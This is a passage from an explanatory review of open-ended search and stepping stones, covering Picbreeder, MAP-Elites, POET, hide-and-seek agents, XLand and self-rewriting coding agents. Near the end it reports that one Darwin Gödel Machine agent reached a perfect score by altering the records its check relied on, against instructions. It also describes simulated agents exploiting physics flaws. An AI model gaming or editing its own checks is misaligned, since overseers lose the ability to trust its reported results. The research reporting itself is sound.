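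Lehman and Stanley (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained each network on part of its inputs, first towards a changed version of its pattern and then back to the original, and repeated the cycle many times. Then they measured how much the network had forgotten on the inputs they had left out. Picbreeder networks, and networks that Lehman and Stanley had built by hand for $|x|$, forgot substantially less than conventionally trained networks that had started out fitting the same pattern. The advantage depended on changes that suited the network's organisation. Incompatible changes, or compatible ones that are too large, can destroy that organisation. The result is direct evidence that networks with the same outputs can differ in how they learn later, although these networks were tiny and the researchers chose changes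 that suited the well-organised ones.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have fractured representations too. In their trials, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 could do both. A tester can't tell from GPT-4's answers alone whether it had learned one general procedure for adding or enough separate ones to handle both cases. The same is true of any checkpoint tested only on its outputs.

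It is less clear that the absence of a target made the Picbreeder Skull orderly. Kumar and colleagues emphasise the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared in the Skull's ancestry between generations 20 and 36, before the picture looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. But the two Skulls were produced with different algorithms as well as different aims. NEAT never reached the Skull when the Skull was its target, so there is no targeted NEAT Skull to compare with the other two. Kumar and colleagues cite the bloated copies in the 2011 experiment as a sign that the aim matters more than the algorithm, but those were copies of much simpler pictures.

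A network trained toward a fixed target can still be orderly. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent to train a network to draw the Picbreeder Butterfly. A second network learned to compress the first one's internal activity, and the training rewarded the first network both for drawing the picture correctly and for being easy to compress. The first network's internal patterns were more regular than those of a network trained on the picture alone. The researchers conclude that open-ended search may not be necessary for this kind of organisation.

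### A model in place of the users

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with a vision-language model in place of its users (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). The model, which takes in both images and text, was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in most experiments. It chose pictures from grids of 15, published one after 20 generations, and could branch from a shared archive. Each setting had six runs of 2,000 sessions. In one version, a language model wrote 1,000 short personality descriptions, and each session used one. These are the "1,000 agents" in the table below, though one model played them all.

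The model's instructions were to evolve images that resembled familiar real-world objects, but the search did not target any particular picture.

Earle and colleagues compared the archives on four measures. Semantic recall measures how closely an archive's pictures match a list of 1,824 object names. Visual coverage measures how widely the pictures differ according to an image model, and semantic coverage measures how widely their one-sentence captions differ in meaning. Tree balance measures how evenly the family tree branches.

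| Archive | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| 1,000 agents | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| One agent | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

Random branching produces a balanced tree automatically, so a high figure in the last column doesn't indicate quality. On the other three measures, the 1,000 agents came close to the human users and slightly exceeded them in semantic coverage. That lead is doubtful because between 10% and 20% of the 1,000-agent archive consisted of busy, mostly grey patterns that people can't interpret. Earle and colleagues suspect that these work like adversarial images, which trigger a strong response from a model because of its quirks. The captions also came from a Gemini model, so the patterns may have inflated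 the score. Earle and colleagues thought the human archive looked clearly more varied and evocative. The single agent's pictures were hardly more varied than those from random choices.

When the model could see its previous ten steps, several archives filled up with almost photographic pictures of soda cans from above, a subject the model had settled on itself. The project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), shows a ranking from one such run in which every image is a can lid with the maximum rating of 5, given by fresh copies of the model. Cans were almost absent from runs with a memory of zero, one, two or 20 steps, so those runs would have given no reason to predict cans at ten. Earle and colleagues suggest that a longer memory led the model to reinforce its own earlier choices. The runs with 20 steps also had an extra instruction to publish something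 new, which may have prevented this.

The replication also produced a skull, less refined than the human one and bred by a smaller Gemini model. Its weight sweeps fell between the two earlier cases. The picture changed fairly smoothly and usually still looked like a skull, but no weight had an effect as clear as opening the mouth. This result would be expected if searching without a specific target helps to organise a network, but also if NEAT does, since NEAT produced both of the more orderly skulls. Earle and colleagues mention this confound and the difference between the skulls themselves.

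### Targets chosen after the fact

The 2011 experiment measured how often a search that targets a picture reaches it. All 20 runs targeting the Skull failed, which is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 14% per run. The experiment did not measure how often a search with no target would reach the same picture. Woolley and Stanley chose the Skull because users had already found it, so the untargeted search was certain to have succeeded.

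Suppose there are 10,000 recognisable subjects, and each has a 1% chance of turning up somewhere on a site like Picbreeder. About 100 of them will turn up. A researcher picks three of those as targets and runs a program 20 times for each, with a 2% chance of success per run. All 60 runs will fail about 30% of the time. The researcher would then have three pictures that people found without aiming for them and that the program never produced, even though a single targeted run was twice as likely to produce its target as an entire new site would be.

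The real odds may be quite different, but the experiment can't reveal them. To estimate them, someone would have to name the pictures first, rerun the undirected search many times, and count how often each one appeared.

Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that NEAT found the Skull only once, but reply that the result to explain is Picbreeder's steady output of interesting pictures, and that a search method may be valuable for this even if it never repeats a particular one. That is a reasonable defence of undirected search as a way of making discoveries, but it replaces a claim about the Skull with one about a very broad category. Secretan and colleagues found that the ten most common tags, led by "Face" and "Eye", covered 14.2% of the published pictures, so a forecaster who had seen the early gallery could have safely predicted more faces. Even so, these figures describe only what a self-selected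 group chose to keep. They leave out sessions that users abandoned, and one person had published more than 2,500 of the 7,500 pictures.

A developer who worries about a dangerous capability needs to know how likely the skill is to appear in training that does not aim at it, a probability the 2011 experiment did not measure. If other teams have tried to train the skill directly and failed, that is some evidence that it is hard to reach by their method, but little evidence about how often different training would produce it by accident. One surprising skill in a past model doesn't give the rate either, because people notice the skills that appeared and have no list of those that could have appeared but didn't.

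The replication comes closer to the right design. Its 1,824 object names came from an existing dataset, so nobody picked them for having already turned up. But semantic recall averages similarity over the whole list, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate how likely any one object is to appear. To estimate that, researchers would have to count the archives in which each object appears, and six runs per setting would be too few for rare objects. An object missing from all six could still have an almost 40% chance of appearing in the next.

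## Stored partial results, generated tasks and competition

Woolley and Stanley argued that their attempts to copy the Skull failed because selecting by score discarded the kinds of pictures that had originally led to it. One remedy is *quality-diversity search*, which still uses a score but compares each candidate only with others of its kind. It keeps the best one found of each kind, so a candidate that scores poorly overall can survive. Another remedy is to generate new tasks as an agent improves. Agents can also compete, so that each makes the other's task harder. All these methods keep an objective but do not specify how to reach it, and generated tasks and competition also do not specify which skills the agents will need.

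### One champion for each cell

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, the most widely used algorithm of this kind. The experimenter chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features to describe each candidate, such as height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals produces a grid, and each cell holds at most one candidate. The program places some random candidates in the grid, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, copies its candidate with small random changes, and measures the copy's features and score. The features determine the copy's cell. If that cell is empty, the program stores the copy there. Otherwise the copy replaces the existing candidate only if it scores higher.

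A copy often belongs to a different cell from its parent. *Goal switching* happens when a candidate bred from one cell replaces the champion of another. Suppose the cells sort robots by their number of legs, and the fastest two-legged robot moves at 5 units per second while the fastest four-legged one moves at 3. A mutation removes two legs from the four-legged robot, and the resulting robot moves at 6. It becomes the two-legged champion, although its parent was slower than the previous champion. A search that compared all robots by speed might already have discarded the parent.

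Mouret and Clune tried this on small neural networks that took eight pixels as input and had to detect whether both halves of the picture contained a pattern of interest. The grid sorted the networks by connection cost and by how modular they were. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites found better individual networks than a search that rewarded only correct answers, even though that search was designed only to find the best network. Mouret and Clune called the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo the experiments, so it is safer to rely on the direction of the result than on its size.

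They also traced the champions' ancestry. Most had parents in nearby cells, and none of those sampled had a parent more than halfway across the grid. But the full ancestries of four randomly chosen champions passed through many regions.

The frequency of goal switching varies between problems. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which used quality-diversity search to generate sounds, reports that new champions almost always descended from a champion in another cell, compared with 63.2% of new champions in earlier studies. Smaller cells would make more offspring land outside their parent's cell, so a high rate doesn't prove that the search is working well.

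A better test is whether sharing candidates between cells produces better ones. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment by Nguyen and co-workers in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches that each targeted one cell. In this line of work, called the Innovation Engine, the cells were the categories of an image-recognition network, and the program evolved pictures that the network would confidently assign to each category. A good picture for one category often descended from pictures that had been the best in seemingly unrelated categories.

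### Whether the stored candidates make the difference

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) tested the explanation on the Picbreeder problem in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?* They used MAP-Elites and a conventional search to reproduce pictures that users had bred, and MAP-Elites matched the pictures far better. They suggest that it collected promising stepping stones and protected each in its own cell. Their two-page paper is direct evidence that storing variety can improve a search for a chosen picture. It doesn't show that an untargeted search would probably find that picture, because MAP-Elites was also selecting for similarity to the target.

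A better score can help too. In *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, Dean and Cheney kept NEAT, the algorithm behind Picbreeder, but measured resemblance to the target picture by the features that a trained image network extracts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, NEAT averaged 0.44 over 40 trials on five pictures, four of them from Picbreeder. Tuning each new network by gradient descent raised this to 0.62, and also adding wave-like inputs raised it to 0.71. The score was not the only thing guiding the search, because NEAT already protects some variety by grouping similar networks into species. Dean and Cheney did not run MAP-Elites, so their results don't show which method copies pictures better.

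Most comparisons also test quality-diversity search against searches that optimise a single score. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023) points out that few use searches with several objectives, which can preserve variety in another way. Nordmoen, Veenstra and colleagues (2020) made such a comparison in *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics*. They evolved simulated robots built from up to 20 modules, some rigid and some with a motorised joint. One search rewarded only distance travelled. Another rewarded distance and an unusual body as separate objectives. MAP-Elites kept the best robot for each combination of rigid and jointed modules. They ran each method 30 times, with 100,000 evaluations per run. MAP-Elites produced the fastest robots and the widest range of bodies.

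Nordmoen and colleagues then moved the final populations to two harder landscapes with walls and continued each search for another 50,000 evaluations. MAP-Elites again did best. But when all three searches started from the MAP-Elites population, their results did not differ significantly. The advantage of MAP-Elites therefore came from building a varied collection of good robots, which ordinary direct optimisation could then exploit just as effectively.

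The robots' ancestry fits this account. Champions from MAP-Elites had ancestors with a wider range of bodies, and a simple statistical model based on the ancestors' variety and quality accounted for about 91% of the variation in the best speeds. This is a correlation, and the algorithms also differed in other ways. In an earlier study by the same group, MAP-Elites showed no measurable advantage. It gained one after the researchers changed it to select parents whose previous offspring had often been added to the grid.

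In *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025) looked for stepping stones in a robot navigation task. They drew each search as a network of the solutions it had visited and looked for those that many paths passed through. Stepping stones were clearer in MAP-Elites than in a conventional genetic algorithm, especially when a robot's controller had a direct and local encoding. As with novelty search, the results therefore depend partly on how changes to a robot's encoding affect its behavior.

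A grid can also slow a search. In a simple test with a one-dimensional space, *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (2017) found that novelty search discovered the available stepping stones fastest. MAP-Elites had trouble jumping to a new cell when the cells in its grid were large, and it seldom picked a parent at the edge of the explored region when they were small.

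### What the theorems prove

In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) mathematically compared MAP-Elites with a standard evolutionary algorithm. In MAP-Elites, a new candidate competes with the occupant of its own cell. In the standard algorithm, which keeps a population of fixed size, a new candidate replaces the worst member if it is better. The two algorithms were otherwise the same, with the same mutation method and room for the same number of candidates.

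One of their problems is choosing a limited number of items when each extra item tends to add less than the last, such as placing $k$ sensors to cover as much ground as possible. No known algorithm finds the best choice quickly in every large case, so theorists study how close an algorithm can get in a reasonable time. If returns strictly diminish, MAP-Elites is guaranteed to find a choice worth at least $1-1/e$ of the best one, or about 63%, in an expected time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Qian and colleagues also constructed a case in which the standard algorithm needs exponential expected time to reach even about half of the best value.

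The other problem is set cover, in which each group of elements has a weight and the algorithm must choose groups that together contain all $m$ elements, with the lowest possible total weight. MAP-Elites finds a solution whose weight is at most $\ln m + 1$ times the minimum, again in polynomial expected time. For one constructed case, the standard algorithm needs exponential expected time to find a solution below $2^{m+1}/m$ times the minimum. With 20 elements, those factors are about 4 and about 105,000.

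In the item-choosing problem, MAP-Elites sorts solutions into cells by how many items they contain. It can therefore keep a good set of three sensors while it searches for a good set of four, and it can build the larger set from the smaller one. The standard algorithm may discard the smaller set in favor of larger sets that score higher but don't lead to better solutions.

These theorems show that protecting partial solutions can turn a practically impossible search into a feasible one. But they cover two classes of problem, assume a helpful choice of cells and involve only one rival algorithm, so they don't show that direct optimisation must fail in general. A greedy method, which adds whichever item helps most at each step, has long been known to have the same guarantees on these problems.

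Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the archive to video games. The program stores interestingly different states of the game, together with the actions that led to each. It picks a stored state, returns to it, explores from there, and adds any new kinds of state it reaches. An agent that always restarts from the beginning may never get back to a promising state to explore beyond it. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) describe Go-Explore's results as dramatic improvements on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two games on which earlier methods had failed. In these games, points are rare or misleading until the player has gone a long way.

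### Courses that change with the walkers

MAP-Elites and Go-Explore collect partial results within a task that somebody has fixed. Wang and colleagues wrote *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* about an algorithm that also generates the tasks. POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. It begins with one flat course and one untrained neural network, and then repeats these steps:

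1. **Mutate the courses.** When a walker scores at least 200 on its course, the program may copy that course and change some of the obstacles at random, for example by widening the gaps.
2. **Filter the new courses.** The parent course's walker tries each one. The program discards courses on which it scores below 50 or above 300, since they are too hard or too easy. It ranks the others by how much they differ from earlier courses, and gives priority to the most unusual.
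3. **Train the walkers.** The program adjusts each walker's network to raise its score on its own course.
4. **Try transfers.** At intervals, the program tests every walker on every other course, both as it is and after one training step there. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

POET optimises its walkers directly within every course. They earn reward for moving forward and lose a little for tilting and for motor effort. Nobody chooses a final course for them to master, but walking over obstacles is a target throughout.

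Wang and colleagues tested whether direct optimisation alone could solve courses that POET had created and solved. They trained new walkers from scratch with the same training method, in five runs of up to 16,000 steps per course. A walker needed a score of 230 to count as having solved a course. The best direct runs scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, while POET's walkers had passed 230 on all three. On two further courses, one with steep stairs and one with mixed obstacles, the best direct runs scored 24.0 and 19.2.

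A walker loses 100 points if it falls, so stopping in front of a dangerous gap is safer than trying to cross it. The directly trained walkers learned to move forward and then freeze. On the gap course, one put a foot into the first wide gap, balanced, and stood there until time ran out. This is a deceptive objective in Lehman and Stanley's sense. These controls don't rule out the possibility that a smaller penalty for falling would also have helped.

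Wang and colleagues next added a curriculum to the direct method. A walker started on flat ground, and each time it scored 200, the program moved it to a slightly harder course by raising some obstacle settings towards their values in the target course. This control often solved targets in the lowest of three difficulty classes but failed in the two higher ones, so a single sequence of increasingly hard courses was not enough. However, this curriculum chose its increases at random and never returned to easier courses, and one that adapted to the walker's mistakes might have done better.

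POET's own transfers were often less orderly. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. At iteration 400, a copy moved to a new course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and it eventually learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, the program transferred this upright walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349 after further training. When Wang and colleagues trained the crouching walker on the flat course for 3,000 iterations without transfers, it kept crouching and reached only 309, so training on the stumps had led to a better gait for flat ground.

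### POET's larger computing bill

Wang and colleagues gave each curriculum run as many training steps as POET had used on the target course and its ancestors, including the ancestors of transferred walkers. That budget is fair for testing whether a single path can reach the target, but it leaves out the steps POET used on courses that turned out to be off the path. POET had to train on those courses too, because it could not predict which ones would matter.

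A full POET run takes far more computation than direct training, which used 16,000 steps for one run, or 80,000 for all five. In the main experiment, each POET run lasted up to 25,200 iterations with up to 20 active courses, which allows about 504,000 training steps, and took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Transfers added up to 360,000 more steps, because each visiting walker took one training step before its second trial, and each run had roughly 18,900 rounds of trials with up to 19 visitors in each. These totals give only a rough scale, because the courses in the from-scratch test came from separate runs with fewer types of obstacle.

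The total amounts of computation were therefore not comparable if the goal was to solve one particular course. The comparison is more favorable to POET if the goal is to solve many courses, because they share the computation. Longer direct runs probably would not have helped, because the runs were already twice as long as those in an earlier study of the same type of walker, and the walkers had stopped in front of the obstacles. More runs from different random starts might have helped, since five failures on a course are compatible with a success rate of up to about 45% per run.

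As with the Skull, the researchers chose targets that the less direct search had already reached. They have only one POET score for each course, so nobody knows how often another POET run would solve a similar one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET isn't guaranteed to reach any target chosen beforehand.

Switching off the transfers is a better test because it doesn't require a target picked from POET's successes. In the three normal runs, 49% to 54% of the rounds of transfer trials gave a course a new walker. Three runs without transfers created and solved no courses in the highest difficulty class, which all three normal runs had reached. This is good evidence that exchanging walkers between courses matters, though the runs without transfers also lacked the extra computing that transfers use.

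### Opponents who change the task

Competition can generate new tasks without a program to design them, because whenever one side improves, the other faces a different problem. OpenAI's hide-and-seek study, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), put two teams of agents in simulated rooms with boxes and ramps that they could move and lock. The hiders gained a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, so the agents got no direct reward for using objects.

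The seekers first learned to chase, and the hiders learned to run away. The hiders then built shelters by pushing boxes into doorways and locking them. The seekers responded by moving ramps to the walls and climbing over. The hiders then locked the ramps, or took them into the shelter, before the seekers could reach them. After much more training, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box, grip the box, and ride it to the shelter. Finally, the hiders learned to lock every box and ramp during the preparation time.

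OpenAI reported that its researchers had not known the environment supported some of these strategies. Agents could ride boxes because the simulation let them move whether or not they were standing on the floor, so an agent on top of a box could hold on to it and move them both. In other versions, agents exploited flaws in the simulated physics. Some hiders pushed ramps through the walls and out of the play area, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by hitting a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

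The researchers compared competition with *intrinsic motivation*, a method close to novelty search in which an agent earns reward for reaching states it has rarely or never seen. Agents trained this way also moved objects, but their behaviour looked less like purposeful tool use. The researchers then trained agents from both groups, and new agents, on five tests of skills such as remembering, counting and building. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than the others on three tests. On counting objects, they did slightly worse than the agents trained by intrinsic motivation. They learned to build a shelter a little more slowly than new agents, despite having built shelters throughout their earlier training.

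Competition produced a striking sequence of behaviours but only modest gains on other tasks. The agents may have learned to barricade a particular kind of room without learning much about building in general.

### Tasks held out from training

DeepMind's XLand project combined generated tasks with other players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes simulated three-dimensional worlds in which a program varied the terrain, the objects, the goals and the other agents' aims. Like POET, the program selected for tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current ability. The last generation of agents trained on about 3.4 million different tasks, and each agent took about 200 billion steps. They scored at least some reward on nearly all the generated test tasks, and could play hand-designed games that were not in their training, including versions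 of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

DeepMind also selected some complex new tasks and trained the agents on each for about 30 minutes. The agents adapted quickly, while agents trained on those tasks from scratch didn't learn them at all. As with POET's comparison, the earlier computing has to be counted too. The 30 minutes followed 200 billion steps of training, so the result shows the value of broad preparation more clearly than any saving in total computing.

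AdA, the successor introduced in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), had to learn during the test. Many tasks had hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touched. The agent had several attempts at each task, and its network kept a memory of the earlier ones. On hand-designed tasks held out from training, it used early attempts to experiment and later ones to apply what it had found. It improved over about the same number of minutes as human players. Training worked better with tasks at the edge of the agent's ability than with tasks chosen at random. Much of this training involved a single agent, so this kind of generality does not require competition.

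In both projects, the held-out tasks used the same simulated world and the same kinds of objects and rules as the training tasks. They therefore test whether an agent can handle new combinations of those objects and rules, but not whether it can transfer to a different setting.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the approach with very different tasks. A program generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics problems, in which an agent controls motors and thrusters to make one shape touch another without touching a third. The trained agent solved some hand-designed problems it had never seen. After further training on selected problems, it solved some that agents trained from scratch could not solve at all. DeepMind's SIMA 2, also from 2025, practises on generated tasks too, but it starts from a large language model, so its general skills may come from that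 model.

### What the rules reveal beforehand

A forecaster can see from the MAP-Elites grid which kinds of candidate the search will try to improve. In the modular-robot experiment, anyone who knew the two features could have predicted that the search would collect robots with different numbers of joints. The search usually reaches a new cell from a nearby one, so the cells around the current champions are the most likely to fill next. But the forecaster can't tell from the grid whether a candidate for a given cell exists, how good it will be, or which distant ancestor will make it reachable. Nordmoen and colleagues say that when the environment changes, it is difficult to predict whether a search will find a solution.

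POET's rules give tighter limits because they list the types of obstacle, set a maximum for each and keep the walker's body fixed. A forecaster could therefore have predicted wider gaps and higher stumps, and an eventual end to the increase once courses reached the maximum settings. The filter also makes sudden leaps in difficulty unlikely, because an existing walker must already have some success on each new course. But the forecaster could not have predicted from the rules that learning to jump over stumps would improve walking on flat ground. Even with a full record of the courses, they would have had to test the walkers to learn which skills would transfer. POET runs those tests, but they reveal a transfer only once it is already possible.

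The range of tasks in XLand and AdA supports a forecast that agents will improve broadly on new tasks built from the same parts. It is less useful for forecasting performance on any particular task, because an agent can fail on one unfamiliar combination while its average score keeps rising.

Someone could have predicted shelters and ramps from the rules of hide-and-seek. The designers had supplied movable boxes, locks and a reward for staying out of sight, and a ramp is an obvious way over a wall. By asking what the losing side could still do after each strategy, a forecaster could have predicted several rounds of counter-strategies. The rules also made it possible to ride a box, since an agent could grip a box it was standing on and move without touching the floor. A tester who tried that combination would have discovered box riding before any agent did. Predicting it required checking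 what the simulation permitted, including actions impossible with a real box, and then judging whether agents would ever learn them in training.

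## Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent that edits its own program has a much wider choice of actions than the hide-and-seek agents, which could use only the objects and actions their designers supplied. Such an agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the surrounding program that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that update the model from methods that update the scaffold. The systems in this section change only the scaffold, so any gain comes from making better use of the same model.

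These agents take their names from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic software, so the newer agents make a change and then test it.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with an archive of one deliberately simple agent. It had a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing files and overwriting them whole. Their system then repeated four steps:

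1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the parent's program.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well. The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

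If an agent solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children, its weight in the draw is

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. A childless agent that solves a fifth of its tasks has a weight of 0.047, so it is about a tenth as likely to become a parent. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are almost equally likely to be chosen.

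This system keeps every working agent, and each has a chance to reproduce unless it already has a perfect score. Unlike novelty search, the system has no behaviour description and doesn't check whether a new agent does anything new.

### Removing the archive and the self-editing

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (real problems in Python projects) and Polyglot (smaller tasks in several programming languages). They also ran versions with parts of the system removed.

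| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive (always edits the latest working agent) | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification (the starting agent makes every edit) | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy (always edits the highest scorer) | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress, but it also had no way to undo a harmful change. The greedy version is a better test of stepping stones because it could always return to its best agent. It achieved about two thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. Direct optimisation therefore worked fairly well here, and allowing weaker agents to become parents improved on it.

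The SWE-bench result comes from a single run, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Runs without the archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each, so the full system also had the advantage of higher spending. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The greedy version's 30% is well below that range, but measuring the gap reliably would require more greedy runs.

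### The ancestors of the best agent

The best SWE-bench agent came from a line whose score fell below the parent's at iterations 4 and 56 before rising again. One early change made the agent try again if its solution was empty or altered only test files. Another let it view selected lines of a file. A third replaced the command for overwriting files with one that replaces a single exact piece of text. The agent with this third change, number 24, scored 40.5%, and many later agents descended from it. Further changes made the agent produce several solutions, learn from failed attempts and use a model to choose the best result.

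The two dips are only weak evidence that the search had to pass through worse agents. An agent that can solve 40% of such tasks typically scores about six percentage points above or below that on a random set of 60, so a small drop may be chance. The greedy version's lower final score is better evidence.

Like agent 24, agent 6 was meant to edit files in smaller pieces, but it kept the old command and added settings to it. It scored 23.3%. A forecaster who knew only that the next agent would have a finer editing tool could not have predicted which of the two scores it would get.

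### A targeted score and an untargeted route

Coding was a targeted capability, since the benchmark score was an explicit objective and o1's instructions asked for improvements to general coding ability. But Zhang and colleagues did not specify the text-replacement tool, the habit of retrying or the order in which the agent acquired them. Similar tools were presumably in the underlying models' training data, so the search only had to find versions that worked in this agent.

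A forecaster could reasonably have predicted that the agent's coding score would rise and that its editing tool would improve, since the first one was so crude. The size of the gain and the particular changes that led to it were much harder to predict.

Training toward a benchmark can also produce skills that help only on that benchmark. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) warns that repeated optimisation against a fixed set of tasks may encourage this. Zhang and colleagues tested for the problem by moving their agents to other tasks and models. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

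Transfer between models was less consistent. The Polyglot agent had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini. On the full benchmark, it beat the starting agent by only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about three of the 225 tasks in each case. Some of its improvements therefore seem to have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

A score can rise without any improvement in the skill. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by changing the records the check relied on, so the check no longer detected the problem. The agent had been told to leave that part alone. Another agent, which had partly solved the problem, scored lower. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that such cheating was more frequent when the code was not hidden.

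### Changing the procedure that proposes changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't alter the step in which o1 proposes improvements. Its design also relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at the test tasks will get better at editing its own code. This is plausible when the test tasks involve coding, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would not necessarily become a better programmer.

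*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A *hyperagent* is one program with two parts. Its *task agent* does the task, and its *meta agent* edits the whole program, including the meta agent's own code. At the start, the task agent only passed the task to a language model and returned the answer. The meta agent received the code, earlier test results and an instruction to modify any part of the program. The rules for choosing parents and running tests stayed fixed in the main experiments.

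The researchers used four domains:

- coding tasks from Polyglot
- predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper
- writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot
- grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, which they reserved for testing transfer

On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which used a proposal step built specifically for coding, had improved from 14.2% to 30.7%. The next table gives median test scores over five runs for paper review and robot rewards, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

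| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
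| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The jump from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review exaggerates how much better the agent became at judging papers, because the starting agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. The version that researchers adapted by hand to each domain is a fairer comparison. Hyperagents had higher medians than that version, but the differences were not statistically significant. Hyperagents did significantly better than the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive.

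In the robot test, agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and then had to write one that would raise the robot's torso as high as possible. Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that taught the robot to jump, while agents from the hand-adapted version often wrote rewards that made it stand tall, which is a local optimum.

Some hyperagents also wrote code to track scores across generations and store notes about earlier changes, though Zhang and colleagues had not asked for either. One note recorded that a correction had gone too far and left an agent accepting 94% of papers, and the next change made the criteria stricter. A forecaster might have guessed that some record-keeping would appear, because the meta agent received past results and knew how many iterations remained.

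### Improvements carried to a new domain

To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on papers and robots and gave it the mathematics grading task. They kept its meta agent unchanged, let it produce 50 new agents, and measured the gain in test score. The median gain was 0.630, compared with zero for the initial hyperagent. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, with an interval of 0.0 to 0.560. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing.

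The meta agents had evidently learned something useful outside the domains where they evolved. It is less clear how much they learned about improving a grader, because the transferred agents also started at 0.0 and had to work out how to handle the new task. The researchers also chose the hyperagents whose descendants improved most in the earlier runs, so an average hyperagent might transfer less well.

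In a longer experiment, the meta agent could keep changing for 200 iterations. Hyperagents with earlier experience reached a final score of 0.640, and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The clearest benefit of transfer was therefore faster early progress. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

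### Scoring agents by their descendants

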